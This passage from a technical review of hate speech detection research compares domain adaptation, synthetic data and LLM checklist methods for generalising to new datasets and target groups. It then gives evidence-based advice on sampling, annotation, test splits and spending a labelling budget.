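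| Davidson | 0.682 | 0.635 (PubFigs-L) |
| Waseem | 0.380 | 0.605 (PubFigs-L) |
| Reddit | 0.846 | 0.838 (Gab) |
| Gab | 0.874 | 0.808 (Reddit) |
| Fox News comments | 0.615 | 0.574 (Stormfront) |
| Stormfront | 0.683 | 0.565 (Gab) |
| Mandl | 0.531 | 0.596 (PubFigs-L) |
| HatEval | 0.645 | 0.586 (PubFigs-L) |
| PubFigs-L | 0.618 | 0.566 (Stormfront) |

The shared model beats the best single-dataset model on seven of the nine datasets. This is a demanding comparison, because a moderator wouldn't know in advance which single dataset would work best. But the shared model had far more training data than any single-dataset model, and Yuan and Rizoiu didn't test an ordinary BERT trained on the same eight datasets with one output. The gains may come from the extra data rather than the separate outputs. The two highest scores are on the Reddit and Gab datasets, which one team built with the same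 keywords.

On Waseem, the shared model does worse than a model that flags nothing, which would score 0.405. A second version, in which the existing outputs vote on each tweet, also scores 0.405. Another table in the paper gives the shared model 0.50 on Waseem, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Yuan and Rizoiu attribute the poor results on Waseem to its very specific labels. They also counted Davidson's offensive tweets as harmful, which makes 83% of that dataset harmful, so their models learned to find abuse more than hate speech.

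The shared training also did not stop the model from reacting to the names of groups. When Yuan and Rizoiu ran a version of it on 305,235 tweets by public figures, it flagged more tweets by Ilhan Omar, a Muslim congresswoman, than by any other left-leaning figure. The words "muslim" and "muslims" appeared 438 times in the flagged tweets, and the team suspects that many of these were false alarms.

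### Adapting to a new group with unlabelled posts

Unlabelled posts about a new group are much easier to get than labelled ones. Domain adaptation uses them to adjust a model trained on labelled posts about other groups. Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups* (2022).

They used only HateXplain, whose annotators recorded the target of every post, including the normal and offensive ones. This allowed the team to keep the groups apart in all three classes, which the study that re-cut datasets by target group could not do for its harmless posts. They kept posts with a single target and had enough data for three categories: race, religion and sexual orientation. They trained a small LSTM on one category and tested it on the others. The three adaptation methods work as follows:

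- MixUp blends the network's internal representations of two posts and blends their labels in the same proportion, which discourages abrupt changes between classes. For unlabelled posts, it uses the network's own predictions as labels.
- Adversarial adaptation adds a second network that tries to tell whether a post is about the old category or the new one. The main network learns to represent posts in a way that makes this impossible, so it has to rely on features that both categories share.
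- Curriculum labelling lets the trained model label the new posts. The team added the 20% it was most confident about to the training data, retrained from scratch, and repeated this with 40%, 60% and so on.

The table shows macro-F1 over the three classes, averaged over all pairs of categories.

| Method | Tested on the training category | Tested on the new category |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.483 | 0.450 |
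| Added machine-translated copies of posts | 0.490 | 0.455 |
| Added copies and balanced the classes | 0.513 | 0.475 |
| MixUp | 0.510 | 0.476 |
| Adversarial | 0.517 | 0.496 |
| Curriculum labelling | 0.525 | 0.498 |

Ludwig and colleagues report relative gains of 5.8% to 10.7% over the model in the first row. But the three adaptation methods also used the translated copies and balanced classes, so the fair baseline is the model with both of those changes, which scores 0.475. Compared with that model, curriculum labelling gains 2.3 points (4.8%) and MixUp gains almost nothing. About half of the 10.7% gain therefore comes from the translated copies and the balancing, which need no posts about the new group.

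Changing the category lowers scores by only 3 to 4 points here, but the models were weak even on their own category. The choice of training data made a bigger difference. Without adaptation, a model trained on posts about race scored 0.52 on religion, while a model trained on religion scored 0.47. On posts about sexual orientation, training on race gave 0.50 and training on sexual orientation gave 0.42. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this to the number of training posts, which was small overall but largest for race.

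No method was best for every pair of categories, and a moderator would need labelled posts about the new group to find out which one to use. Curriculum labelling can also make a model worse, because the model's mistakes become training labels. After this training, one model treated an open statement of hatred of Jews as evidence against hate speech. The unlabelled posts in the experiment came from a dataset with plenty of hate. Hate is much rarer in a random sample such as HateDay's, so unlabelled posts straight from a platform would contain far fewer examples of it to learn from.

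### Writing synthetic posts about the new group

Sarwar and Murdock (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, also start from unlabelled posts but use them to write new training examples. They explain the method with harmless sentences:

1. They train a tagger on labelled hateful posts to mark the words that name a target or insult it.
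2. They run the tagger on the unlabelled posts. From "Bananas are very yucky!" it extracts "bananas" and "yucky".
3. They run it on 800,000 negative tweets about anything at all and remove the words it marks. "I hate Sundays – they are so dull" becomes a template with two gaps.
4. They pick the 10,000 templates with at least two gaps that most resemble the new posts, and fill the gaps with random words from step 2. This produces "I hate bananas – they are so yucky", which they label as hate speech.
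5. They fill another 10,000 templates that have at most one gap and label these as harmless, because an insult without a target isn't hate speech.

They added these sentences to tweets from Waseem and Davidson, trained three kinds of model, and tested them on HatEval, Stormfront and HASOC, an English dataset that contains some Hindi. The abstract reports that recall rose by as much as 278% with no loss of precision. That result comes from HASOC, where a character-based CNN found 879 of the 1,040 hateful posts, up from 234. But its false alarms also rose, from 921 to 3,461 out of 4,226 harmless posts. Its precision was 20% before and after, the same as for a model that flags every post.

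The gains on the other two datasets are smaller but more useful. On HatEval, the word-based LSTM's false alarms fell from 2,284 to 1,415, while its recall fell only from 68% to 65%. On Stormfront, BERT's recall stayed the same and its false alarms fell by about 290. Sarwar and Murdock expect the method to do badly on implicit hate, which rarely has the form of a target plus an insult.

Another team, Bose, Aletras and two colleagues, tested the method with BERT on six pairs of datasets in *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*. It did not beat plain BERT on any of the six, and its macro-F1 averaged 55.4, against 58.1 for plain BERT. The team found that the generated sentences often made no sense.

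### Weakening topic words

Bose and colleagues' method addresses the topic words that make classifiers unreliable, such as "football" in Waseem. They first train BERT to predict missing words in unlabelled posts from the new dataset, so that it adapts to the language there. They then train a simple classifier to tell which dataset a post comes from, and list the words that most clearly identify the old dataset.

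Next they train BERT to detect hate speech on the old dataset. After each pass through the data, they calculate how much each word influences its predictions. Any word that is both typical of the old dataset and influential gets a penalty in the next pass:

total error = classification error + λ × (sum of the squared influence scores of the penalised words)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. To keep the total low, BERT has to rely less on these words and more on the rest of the sentence. When the team trained on Waseem and adapted to HatEval, the list included "sports", "gaming", "football" and "commentary", similar to those Wiegand and colleagues had found by counting.

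The team compared this with penalising a fixed list of words, mostly names of groups, that earlier researchers compiled. The third dataset in the tests, Vidgen, is topic-generic and covers many target groups. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over five runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | No penalty | Words found automatically | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | Vidgen | 56.6 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
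| Waseem | Vidgen | 43.5 | 48.8 | 42.7 |
| Vidgen | HatEval | 66.2 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| Waseem | HatEval | 50.9 | 52.9 | 51.2 |
| Vidgen | Waseem | 61.4 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| HatEval | Waseem | 70.0 | 72.2 | 70.3 |
| Average | | 58.1 | 60.5 | 59.9 |

The automatic list helped on all six pairs, but by only 0.2 to 5.3 points, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The fixed list made little difference except when BERT was trained on Vidgen and tested on Waseem, where it added 9 points. Bose and colleagues suggest that this is because Vidgen mentions so many groups that BERT learns to rely heavily on their names.

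The choice of training data still matters much more than the penalty. With the automatic list, BERT scored 66.4 on HatEval after training on Vidgen and 52.9 after training on Waseem, a gap of 13.5 points. Neither kind of dataset was always better for training, since training on HatEval gave better results on Waseem than training on Vidgen did. BERT trained on Waseem still scored below 50 on Vidgen, which is no better than guessing.

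The method also needs some labels, since Bose and colleagues used around 1,000 labelled posts from the new dataset to choose settings such as λ. Far fewer labelled posts were enough to help in experiments by Nozza and by Williams and colleagues, so training on those 1,000 posts might have helped more than the penalty. Bose and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

They also tested three adaptation methods that others had developed for classifying opinions, and all three scored lower than plain BERT on average. One was an adversarial method similar to the one that worked for Ludwig and colleagues. It gained almost 10 points when BERT was trained on Waseem and tested on Vidgen, but lost 12 when it was trained on Vidgen and tested on HatEval. Ludwig's team suspects that adaptation between datasets goes wrong because the definitions differ as well as the targets, and these results are consistent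 with that.

### Separating the attack from its target

In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues tried to train a model to detect threats regardless of whom they target. They started from PLEAD, a dataset in which annotators marked the parts of each post, such as the target, a threat or a comparison with animals. Models trained on PLEAD don't learn these parts independently. For example, Google's open model Gemma-2-9B detected the threat "should be shot" in a post about lesbians but missed it in a post about Indigenous Australians.

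In real posts, certain insults occur almost only with certain groups. The team therefore generated 364,261 posts in which every target appears equally often with every kind of attack, deliberately including some implausible combinations. They used a formal grammar to produce the combinations and two language models to write them out as posts.

A first experiment tested the models only on finding threats. Gemma trained on PLEAD scored 73.8 on PLEAD and 56.6 on the synthetic posts. When trained instead on a similar number of synthetic posts, it scored 76.1 on the synthetic posts and 73.0 on PLEAD. Training on the balanced synthetic posts therefore carried over to real posts much better than training on real posts carried over to synthetic ones.

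The team then tried the full task, in which the model chooses between "not hateful" and four kinds of hate. They replaced 75% of the PLEAD training posts with synthetic ones and tested the models on eight new sets of synthetic posts. Some of these sets cover groups missing from the synthetic training data, such as pregnant people, veterans and Ukrainians. The table shows micro-F1, which here is the share of posts labelled correctly, averaged over the eight sets.

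| Model | Trained on PLEAD only | With 75% synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, label only | 46.2 | 49.2 |
| Gemma, marks the parts first | 46.9 | 50.3 |
| Llama, label only | 46.8 | 49.5 |
| Llama, marks the parts first | 46.5 | 49.0 |

The gains are about 3 points and may come partly from familiarity with the style, because the same two language models wrote both the synthetic training posts and the test posts. The average also covers tests with familiar targets and new attacks, so it doesn't show how much the training helps with a new group. An expert checked 100 posts from each test set and found that 76% had the correct label, which limits how high a model could score.

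After synthetic training, models that first mark the parts of a post roughly doubled their score for marking, from 23 to 45. This didn't always improve their decisions. The models apply fixed rules to the parts they find, and they did worse on the two sets made up entirely of harmless posts that condemn someone else's hate. They found more of the hateful phrases in these posts, which triggered the rules more often.

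On real PLEAD posts, the models that mark the parts of a post lost less than 2 points when 75% of their training posts were synthetic, while the label-only models lost 12%. With only synthetic posts, performance fell by nearly 30%. Balanced synthetic data can therefore replace much of a real dataset for models that learn the parts, but they still need some real posts labelled in detail.

### Putting the definition in the model's instructions

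A language model can also classify posts from a written definition, without any labelled data. This replaces the choice between generic and specific training data with a choice of how to word the definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) builds definitions from separate elements, such as a list of protected groups, a mention of implicit hate or an exception for merely offensive posts. It puts different combinations into the model's instructions and tests them on three datasets. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that such changes can substantially alter a model's predictions. Wang and Song's test on immigrants is an example of this effect.

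*Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), a study of adapting classifiers on a budget, prompts a Llama model with ten versions of the classification question, each with two labelled examples, and averages the scores. This should make the result depend less on any one wording. But some versions ask about offensive language in general and others about attacks on a group, so the average blends two definitions.

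Evidence on whether instructions can replace training is mixed. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that prompting doesn't remove the gap. In one comparison, language models given only instructions matched trained classifiers on some hate speech benchmarks. In another, trained BERT-style models outperformed prompted models on most of 16 text classification datasets. Both comparisons are older than the models that Wang and Song tested. Those models did very well on HateCheck with instructions alone, but HateCheck is easier than real posts.

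Girón and colleagues divide the definition of hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions. These include whether the post targets a protected group, contains slurs or dehumanising language, or wishes harm, and whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes it. A language model answers each question separately and never has to decide whether the post is hate speech. They then train a decision tree, a kind of flow chart, on the answers and the labels of an existing dataset. The tree can learn, for example, that this dataset's annotators usually counted a slur as hate if the writer endorsed it.

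They tested eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the checklist beat a direct question in almost every case. On HateXplain, it raised the AUC of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model from 0.625 to 0.802. The comparison favours the checklist a little, because its instructions included examples and its tree was trained on labelled posts from other datasets, while the direct question had neither.

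Fine-tuned versions of the same models are a harder comparison for the checklist. Each was trained on one of three datasets: HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech (which covers a wide range of targets) or Stormfront (which comes from a single white supremacist forum). On its training dataset, the fine-tuned version nearly always beat the checklist, usually by a wide margin. On the other datasets, the fine-tuned version had the higher average in 16 of the 24 comparisons and the checklist in eight.

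Girón and colleagues nevertheless report that the checklist consistently improves robustness across datasets. They base this on relative AUC, which divides a model's AUC on a new dataset by its AUC on the dataset it was trained on, so a low score on the training dataset raises the result. Llama with 1 billion parameters, trained on Measuring Hate Speech, has a relative AUC of 108% with the checklist and 99% with fine-tuning, but its average AUC on new datasets is 0.684 with the checklist and 0.851 with fine-tuning.

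One clear advantage of the checklist is that the choice of training data matters less. ETHOS, a small dataset of social media posts, served only as a test set, so scores on it are comparable across training sets. The table shows AUC on ETHOS.

| Model | Checklist: Measuring Hate Speech | Checklist: HateXplain | Checklist: Stormfront | Fine-tuned: Measuring Hate Speech | Fine-tuned: HateXplain | Fine-tuned: Stormfront |
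|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.698 | 0.557 | 0.745 | 0.865 | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.886 | 0.878 | 0.889 | 0.875 | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.883 | 0.882 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.882 | 0.829 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.850 | 0.717 | 0.845 | 0.880 | 0.852 | 0.868 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 0.893 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.895 | 0.864 | 0.886 |
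| Mistral, 24 billion | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.891 | 0.852 | 0.867 |
| BERT | – | – | – | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.737 |

With the checklist, the scores of six of the eight models vary by at most 2 points depending on which dataset the tree learned from. When the same six models are fine-tuned instead, the choice of dataset changes their scores by up to 16 points, although the largest change comes from one Mistral run that did badly on every new dataset. The checklist questions don't mention particular groups, so a rule that the tree learns from a white supremacist forum can apply to posts about anyone. The model has to answer ten questions per post, which took the largest model 2.7 seconds on a single graphics card.

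The last row suggests that using a larger model is a simpler way to narrow the gap. Even the smallest Llama, fine-tuned on the same data, beat BERT by 7 to 9 points on ETHOS, more than most of the adaptation methods gained on their own measures. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports the same trend for implicit hate, with larger models doing better on datasets they hadn't been trained on. It also found that fine-tuning all of one large model, NV-Embed, instead of training only a simple classifier on top of it, raised scores by less than 2 points on the training dataset but by up to 7 on others.

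## Choices for people who build datasets

Most of the methods above improved scores by only a few points, and the choice of training data often mattered more. People who build a dataset decide, for everyone who later trains on it, what kinds of hate to cover, how to find posts, what to put in the normal class, what to label, how to define hate, how to test and what to publish.

Two guides cover most of these decisions. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) examines 63 public datasets and draws recommendations from them. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) divides the work into seven steps, from defining hate to merging the annotators' labels, and illustrates them with a hypothetical dataset about hatred of sexual minorities. It does not cover how to sample posts, one of the decisions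 with the best experimental evidence.

| Decision | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|
| Scope | Experiments show that models often miss groups absent from their training data; how broad to go is a judgement |
| Sampling | Experiments |
| Normal class | Experiments on removing one platform's harmless posts; otherwise judgement |
| Target labels | Judgement |
| Definition and annotators | Mostly judgement |
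| Test splits | Experiments, except for splits by date |
| Documentation | Judgement |

### Scope

The right scope for a dataset depends on what the model will be used for. A charity that tracks antisemitism can use a dataset about hatred of Jews alone, while a platform's moderators need one that covers every group their users attack.

Vidgen and Derczynski favour topic-specific datasets. They argue that abuse nearly always targets a particular group and that "general purpose" datasets are unlikely to advance the field. A team that covers one topic can hire annotators who know the group and the slang of those who hate it, and can write guidelines that settle the hard cases. Local knowledge matters too. *NaijaHate* describes how a model trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

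Narrow collection may also be the only practical way to cover a group that people rarely attack. About 0.7% of the tweets in HateDay are hateful. If 2% of those attacked one particular group, annotators would have to read about 7,000 random tweets to find one example. Datasets that cover many groups often contain little about the rarely attacked ones. Zhang and colleagues report that in HateXplain, the three most frequent groups together account for 44.4% of the labelled posts and the ten least frequent for 2.7%.

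The Nigerian study also compared training sets with different scopes by training the same model, XLM-T, on four datasets and testing it on 1,965 Nigerian tweets. The metric is average precision, and a random ranking would score about 50 because half of the tweets are hateful.

| Training data | What it covers | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Many groups, mostly American posts | 51.8 |
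| HSCodeMix | Any hate, during two Nigerian political events | 63.7 |
| HERDPhobia | Hatred of Fulani herdsmen in Nigeria | 68.9 |
| NaijaHate | Several named groups in Nigeria | 84.5 |

The NaijaHate paper presents HERDPhobia as a warning against a narrow focus, because the model trained on it did poorly on other hate, such as misogyny. But that model still beat the models trained on the two datasets with a broader scope, so Nigerian posts about one group were more useful here than American posts about many. The model trained on NaijaHate did best by a wide margin, though the same annotators labelled its training and test tweets, which gave it an advantage.

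For a general platform, covering several named topics is a reasonable compromise. The team can guarantee each group a share of the posts and still write guidelines for each one. Williams and colleagues' fixed-budget runs also support variety, since a small mixed training set beat a larger one about a single profession.

### Sampling

Hate is too rare for random sampling to supply much training data. For *NaijaHate*, three annotators read each of 30,000 random tweets and found 49 hateful ones. Most teams therefore look for posts that are likely to be hateful. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) counts the methods used to collect 135 datasets, 47 of which combine more than one.

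| Method | Datasets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Search for keywords or hashtags | 73 | Models learn the search terms, and other wording is missing |
| Collect posts sent to chosen accounts or pages | 26 | Covers only hate against those recipients |
| Collect posts by chosen users | 25 | Models can learn a few people's style |
| Select posts by an existing model's score | 7 | Repeats that model's blind spots |

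A compromise is to draw a random sample first and then add posts that are likely to be hateful, as Founta's team did. *Hidden behind the obvious* calls this boosted random sampling and reports that slurs and profanity are much less common in the Founta dataset than in the Davidson dataset.

Another option is to let a classifier choose which posts to annotate. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), a report on one of a series of competitions, describes training a simple word-based classifier to pick out likely hate from a month's archive of tweets, with the aim of depending less on hand-made word lists. Because a classifier can miss some hate, *ParsHate* (2026), which presents a Persian dataset, also included tweets that its classifier had scored as harmless. For part of the sample, it sorted tweets into ten bands by the classifier's hate score and drew 50 from each band for annotation.

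The *NaijaHate* team went further and retrained the classifier as the labels came in, a method known as active learning:

1. They labelled 1,607 tweets, found with 89 hate-related keywords and 45 names for groups that Nigerians often attack.
2. They trained a classifier on these tweets and ran it on 100 million random ones.
3. They labelled 100 tweets from the 10% with the highest scores.
4. They added these to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process 25 times.

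In the random sample, 93.8% of the hateful tweets contained none of the keywords, so the keywords would have missed nearly all the hate on Nigerian Twitter. The share was 72.5% in the active learning sample and 7.5% in the keyword sample. The team cut the keyword and active learning samples to the same size and class balance, and trained several models on each. The models trained on the active learning sample did consistently better on random tweets. Because size and balance were equal, this is strong evidence that variety in the training data helps.

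In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) simulated active learning on two existing datasets of abuse. Models trained this way on a fraction of the labels performed as well as models trained on the full dataset, and the method was most useful when abuse was rare.

### Sampling by subject: GOTHate

In *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks*, Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues (2023) avoided slur lists in another way, by collecting tweets about seven political subjects, including Brexit, India's withdrawal of high-value banknotes and the 2020 Delhi riots. Annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive, provocative or neutral. The dataset, GOTHate, has 51,367 tweets in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two.

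People on all sides of a subject use the same words, so the classes have similar vocabularies and a classifier can't rely as much on single words. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the difference in vocabulary between hateful and neutral tweets with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two classes use every word equally often. It was 0.118 in GOTHate, 0.319 in Founta and 0.347 in Davidson.

Tweets collected by subject may contain little or no hate. Only 3,715 of the tweets (7%) in this seven-subject dataset are hateful, and 72% of those come from the two collections about the Delhi riots. The Brexit collection has 38 hateful tweets out of 8,127, and the one about the campaign against Donald Trump has 5 out of 2,257.

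Kulkarni and colleagues predicted that models trained on GOTHate would generalise better than models trained on data collected with hashtags and explicit language. They tested this with two other datasets that cover India, RETINA and HASOC19, using a simple classifier based on sequences of words. They measured performance by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on GOTHate | Tested on RETINA | Tested on HASOC19 |
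|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHate | – | 0.645 | 0.610 |
| RETINA | 0.512 | – | 0.518 |
| HASOC19 | 0.546 | 0.583 | – |

The team compares each pair of datasets in both directions. For example, training on GOTHate and testing on RETINA gives a score of 0.645, while the reverse gives 0.512. That comparison is unfair to the other datasets, because GOTHate may be a harder test. Comparing scores on the same test set avoids this problem, and models trained on GOTHate still score higher, by 6 points on RETINA and 9 on HASOC19.

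The evidence is encouraging but limited, because all the scores are low and the datasets differed in size. For this test, the team also merged the hateful and offensive classes. Offensive tweets make up 68% of the merged class, so the scores measure how well models detect insults in general more than how well they detect hate speech.

### The normal class

Whatever the sampling method, the normal class should include harmless posts about the same groups as the hateful class. Otherwise a model can learn that naming a group is a sign of hate. The simplest way to get these posts is to search for both classes with the same neutral words, as Toraman's team did.

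Some harmless posts are especially useful in a dataset. When Tonneau and colleagues examined neutral tweets that detectors had ranked as very hateful, they found many that quoted or reported someone else's hate, such as one that asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the conversation. Showing annotators the conversation would help, yet Vidgen and Derczynski found that the makers of only three out of 63 datasets appear to have done so.

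A team that builds a misogyny dataset will also come across racist posts. It can keep these out of the normal class by dropping them or giving them a separate label, such as "hate against another group". The separate label takes more work, because annotators need guidelines for every kind of hate, but it lets later users merge the dataset with others safely. Researchers haven't measured how much the separate label helps.

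The share of hateful posts in a dataset also affects how much a model flags, so Vidgen and Derczynski advise choosing it to suit the model's use. In the 63 datasets they reviewed, an average of 37% of posts are abusive, a far higher share than on real platforms.

### Target labels

Annotators who judge a post hateful already know whom it attacks, so recording the target takes little extra work. Without target labels, a team can't count the posts about each group, test the model on each group or leave a group out of training. Davidson, one of the most widely used datasets, has no target labels.

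A scheme that allows only one target label per post can't record an attack on Muslim women as an attack on both Muslims and women. Wang and colleagues warn that such schemes underrepresent people with several identities. HateDay's annotators instead wrote the targets in their own words, which allows for groups the team hadn't expected, but someone has to sort the answers later.

It also helps to record which group a harmless post mentions, as HateXplain's annotators did, so that researchers can separate the normal class by group too.

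### A written definition and the people who apply it

Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 23 have no definition of hate speech. Bhandari recommends that teams writing a definition answer five questions from earlier research: which groups count, whether dominant groups are included, who the speaker is, what kind of negative statement is needed, and what consequences the text might have. For example, the definition for an imagined dataset on sexual minorities leaves out attacks on heterosexual people and ignores who the speaker is.

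Bhandari also asks teams to choose between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines give every annotator the same detailed rules, which suits a moderation system that enforces one policy. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own opinion, which suits research on how people disagree about hate. Mixing the two leaves later users unsure whether a label reflects a rule or an opinion.

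GOTHate shows that a vague category is hard to apply. The researchers and lexicographer who developed its guidelines had an agreement score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Agreement with the professional annotators who labelled the full dataset was 0.71, and 60% of the disagreements involved the "provocative" class.

Vidgen and Derczynski prefer trained annotators and want teams to justify crowdsourcing each time they use it. They cite Waseem's finding that systems trained on experts' labels outperform those trained on amateurs' labels. Annotator training can be simple; for example, HateDay's annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7.

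Annotators' backgrounds also affect their labels, especially under descriptive guidelines. Bhandari cites research by Sap and colleagues in which Black annotators were more likely than white annotators to rate anti-Black posts as offensive. A majority vote can erase such differences, so Bhandari advises keeping minority opinions when the annotators are meant to be diverse.

### Test splits

A random split produces test posts that closely resemble the training posts, so the test score can overstate how well a model generalises. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 20,000 English posts from Founta and 2,000 Arabic tweets. Its macro-F1 was 0.70 on held-back tweets from the same Arabic dataset, but 0.26 on the Arabic version of HateCheck, where a model that flags nothing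 scores 0.23.

Dataset builders can publish several splits instead of one:

- To hold out a group, they remove every post that attacks it from the training data. They should also remove harmless posts about it, or the model may learn that the group's name is a sign of harmless text.
- To hold out dates, they train on older posts and test on newer ones.
- To hold out authors, they make sure that nobody has posts in both parts.

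Dataset builders can also include separate tests for unseen targets and unseen attacks, like those in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*. There is less evidence for splitting by date, as Bokaei and colleagues found only a moderate link between overlapping years and good transfer. *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* offers free code that plots when a dataset's posts were written and how many come from each author, so a team can check both for problems before publishing.

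Moderators also need to know how a model performs on ordinary posts. A random sample is the most realistic test, but a score based on only 49 hateful tweets is uncertain. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses a large random sample from a single day and notes that its margins of error leave out how the amount of hate varies from day to day.

Pooling, a method from search engine research, is a cheaper supplement. *NaijaHate* used it to build a test set of 1,965 tweets, labelling 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten models. A pooled test can't reveal hate that all ten models miss, but it contains much more variety than one model would find. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) uses pooling to build a whole dataset.

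### Documentation

Users can judge whether a dataset suits them only if its makers explain how they built it. Vidgen and Derczynski suggest that users ask whether the data fit the task, whether the texts resemble the ones they will classify, whether the class balance is suitable, and how varied the posts are. But of the 63 datasets in their review, 27 have no published guidelines and another 20 have only a brief summary. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of 135 datasets have no information on the annotators' backgrounds, and that the quality checks are missing or unclear for 69.

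Dataset builders should publish at least the search terms, collection dates, annotation guidelines, number of posts per group and each annotator's labels. If the platform's rules and privacy law allow it, they should also publish the text, because datasets that contain only tweet ID numbers shrink as tweets become unavailable. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset lost more than 60% of its content within about a year.

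### Spending 3,000 labels

Suppose a platform's users attack four groups and its moderation team can pay for 3,000 labels. At HateDay's average rate, 3,000 random posts would contain about 21 hateful ones, or about five per group. So suppose the team uses active learning instead, and 30% of the posts it labels are hateful.

Röttger and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much extra labels help. They trained XLM-T on between 10 and 2,000 posts in each of five languages (Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian). They first trained some versions on 20,000 English posts from one of two existing datasets, Founta or Dynabench. People wrote the Dynabench posts to fool hate speech detectors. The table shows the published macro-F1 scores, averaged over the five languages.

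| Trained first on | Own test, 20 labels | Own test, 200 | Own test, 2,000 | HateCheck, 20 labels | HateCheck, 200 | HateCheck, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Founta | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Dynabench | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Increasing the number of labels from 200 to 2,000 raises the score on a dataset's own test set by about 7 points without English data and 4 points with it. Each doubling in that range therefore adds about 2 points without English data and slightly more than 1 with it. The team can use these rates to compare three ways of allocating its labels.

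| Plan | Training labels per group | Rough macro-F1 on a group with labels | Labels left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on one group | 3,000 for one, 0 for three | 0.73 | 0 |
| Equal split | 750 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Existing generic dataset, then top-ups | 300 | 0.68 | 1,800 |

Using all the labels on one group raises its score by about 4 points over an equal split. The other three groups may lose 30 points or more, judging by the study that re-cut datasets by target group. With a 30-point loss, concentrating the labels raises a platform's average score over all hateful posts only if the chosen group receives at least 88% of the hate (30 ÷ 34). With a 10-point loss, the threshold is 71%. These figures are rough because the two studies use different scores, but few platforms will have hate this concentrated.

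Starting from a generic dataset gives nearly the same score as the equal split but uses only 40% of the labels. The team can use 1,000 of the remaining labels for tests, 250 per group, and the last 800 for whichever group has the worst results. Each group's test set would then contain about 75 hateful posts, so a measured recall of 60% would have an uncertainty range of roughly 49% to 71%. This is probably the best plan, although it assumes that findings about new languages also apply to new target groups. Williams and colleagues found that the benefit of new tweets levelled off after 125 to 500, which makes this more plausible.

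An existing dataset has to suit the platform it is reused for. Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, found that training on English data first was hard to beat when there were few labels, except where the English data didn't match the test. The choice also depends on the goal. With few labels, the Founta dataset gave the best results on the test sets of four of the five languages, but Dynabench did far better on HateCheck.

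Further training can also undo the benefit of starting with a broad dataset. A model trained first on Dynabench scored 0.60 on Arabic HateCheck after training on 20 labelled Arabic posts, but 0.31 after training on 2,000. Hindi showed a similar drop, while scores in the other three languages fell by at most 4 points. Röttger and colleagues attribute the drops to the narrow subjects of the Arabic and Hindi datasets. The Arabic posts were collected using keywords about hatred between Islamic sects, and the Hindi posts using hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. These datasets also have the lowest shares of hateful posts, 22% and 12%, and the models ended up flagging almost nothing, which the low shares alone could have caused.

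The team should therefore keep plenty of hateful posts in each top-up and add labels in small rounds. After each round, it should retest the model on all four groups and on a broad test such as HateCheck. It should stop adding posts from a source once the scores no longer rise.
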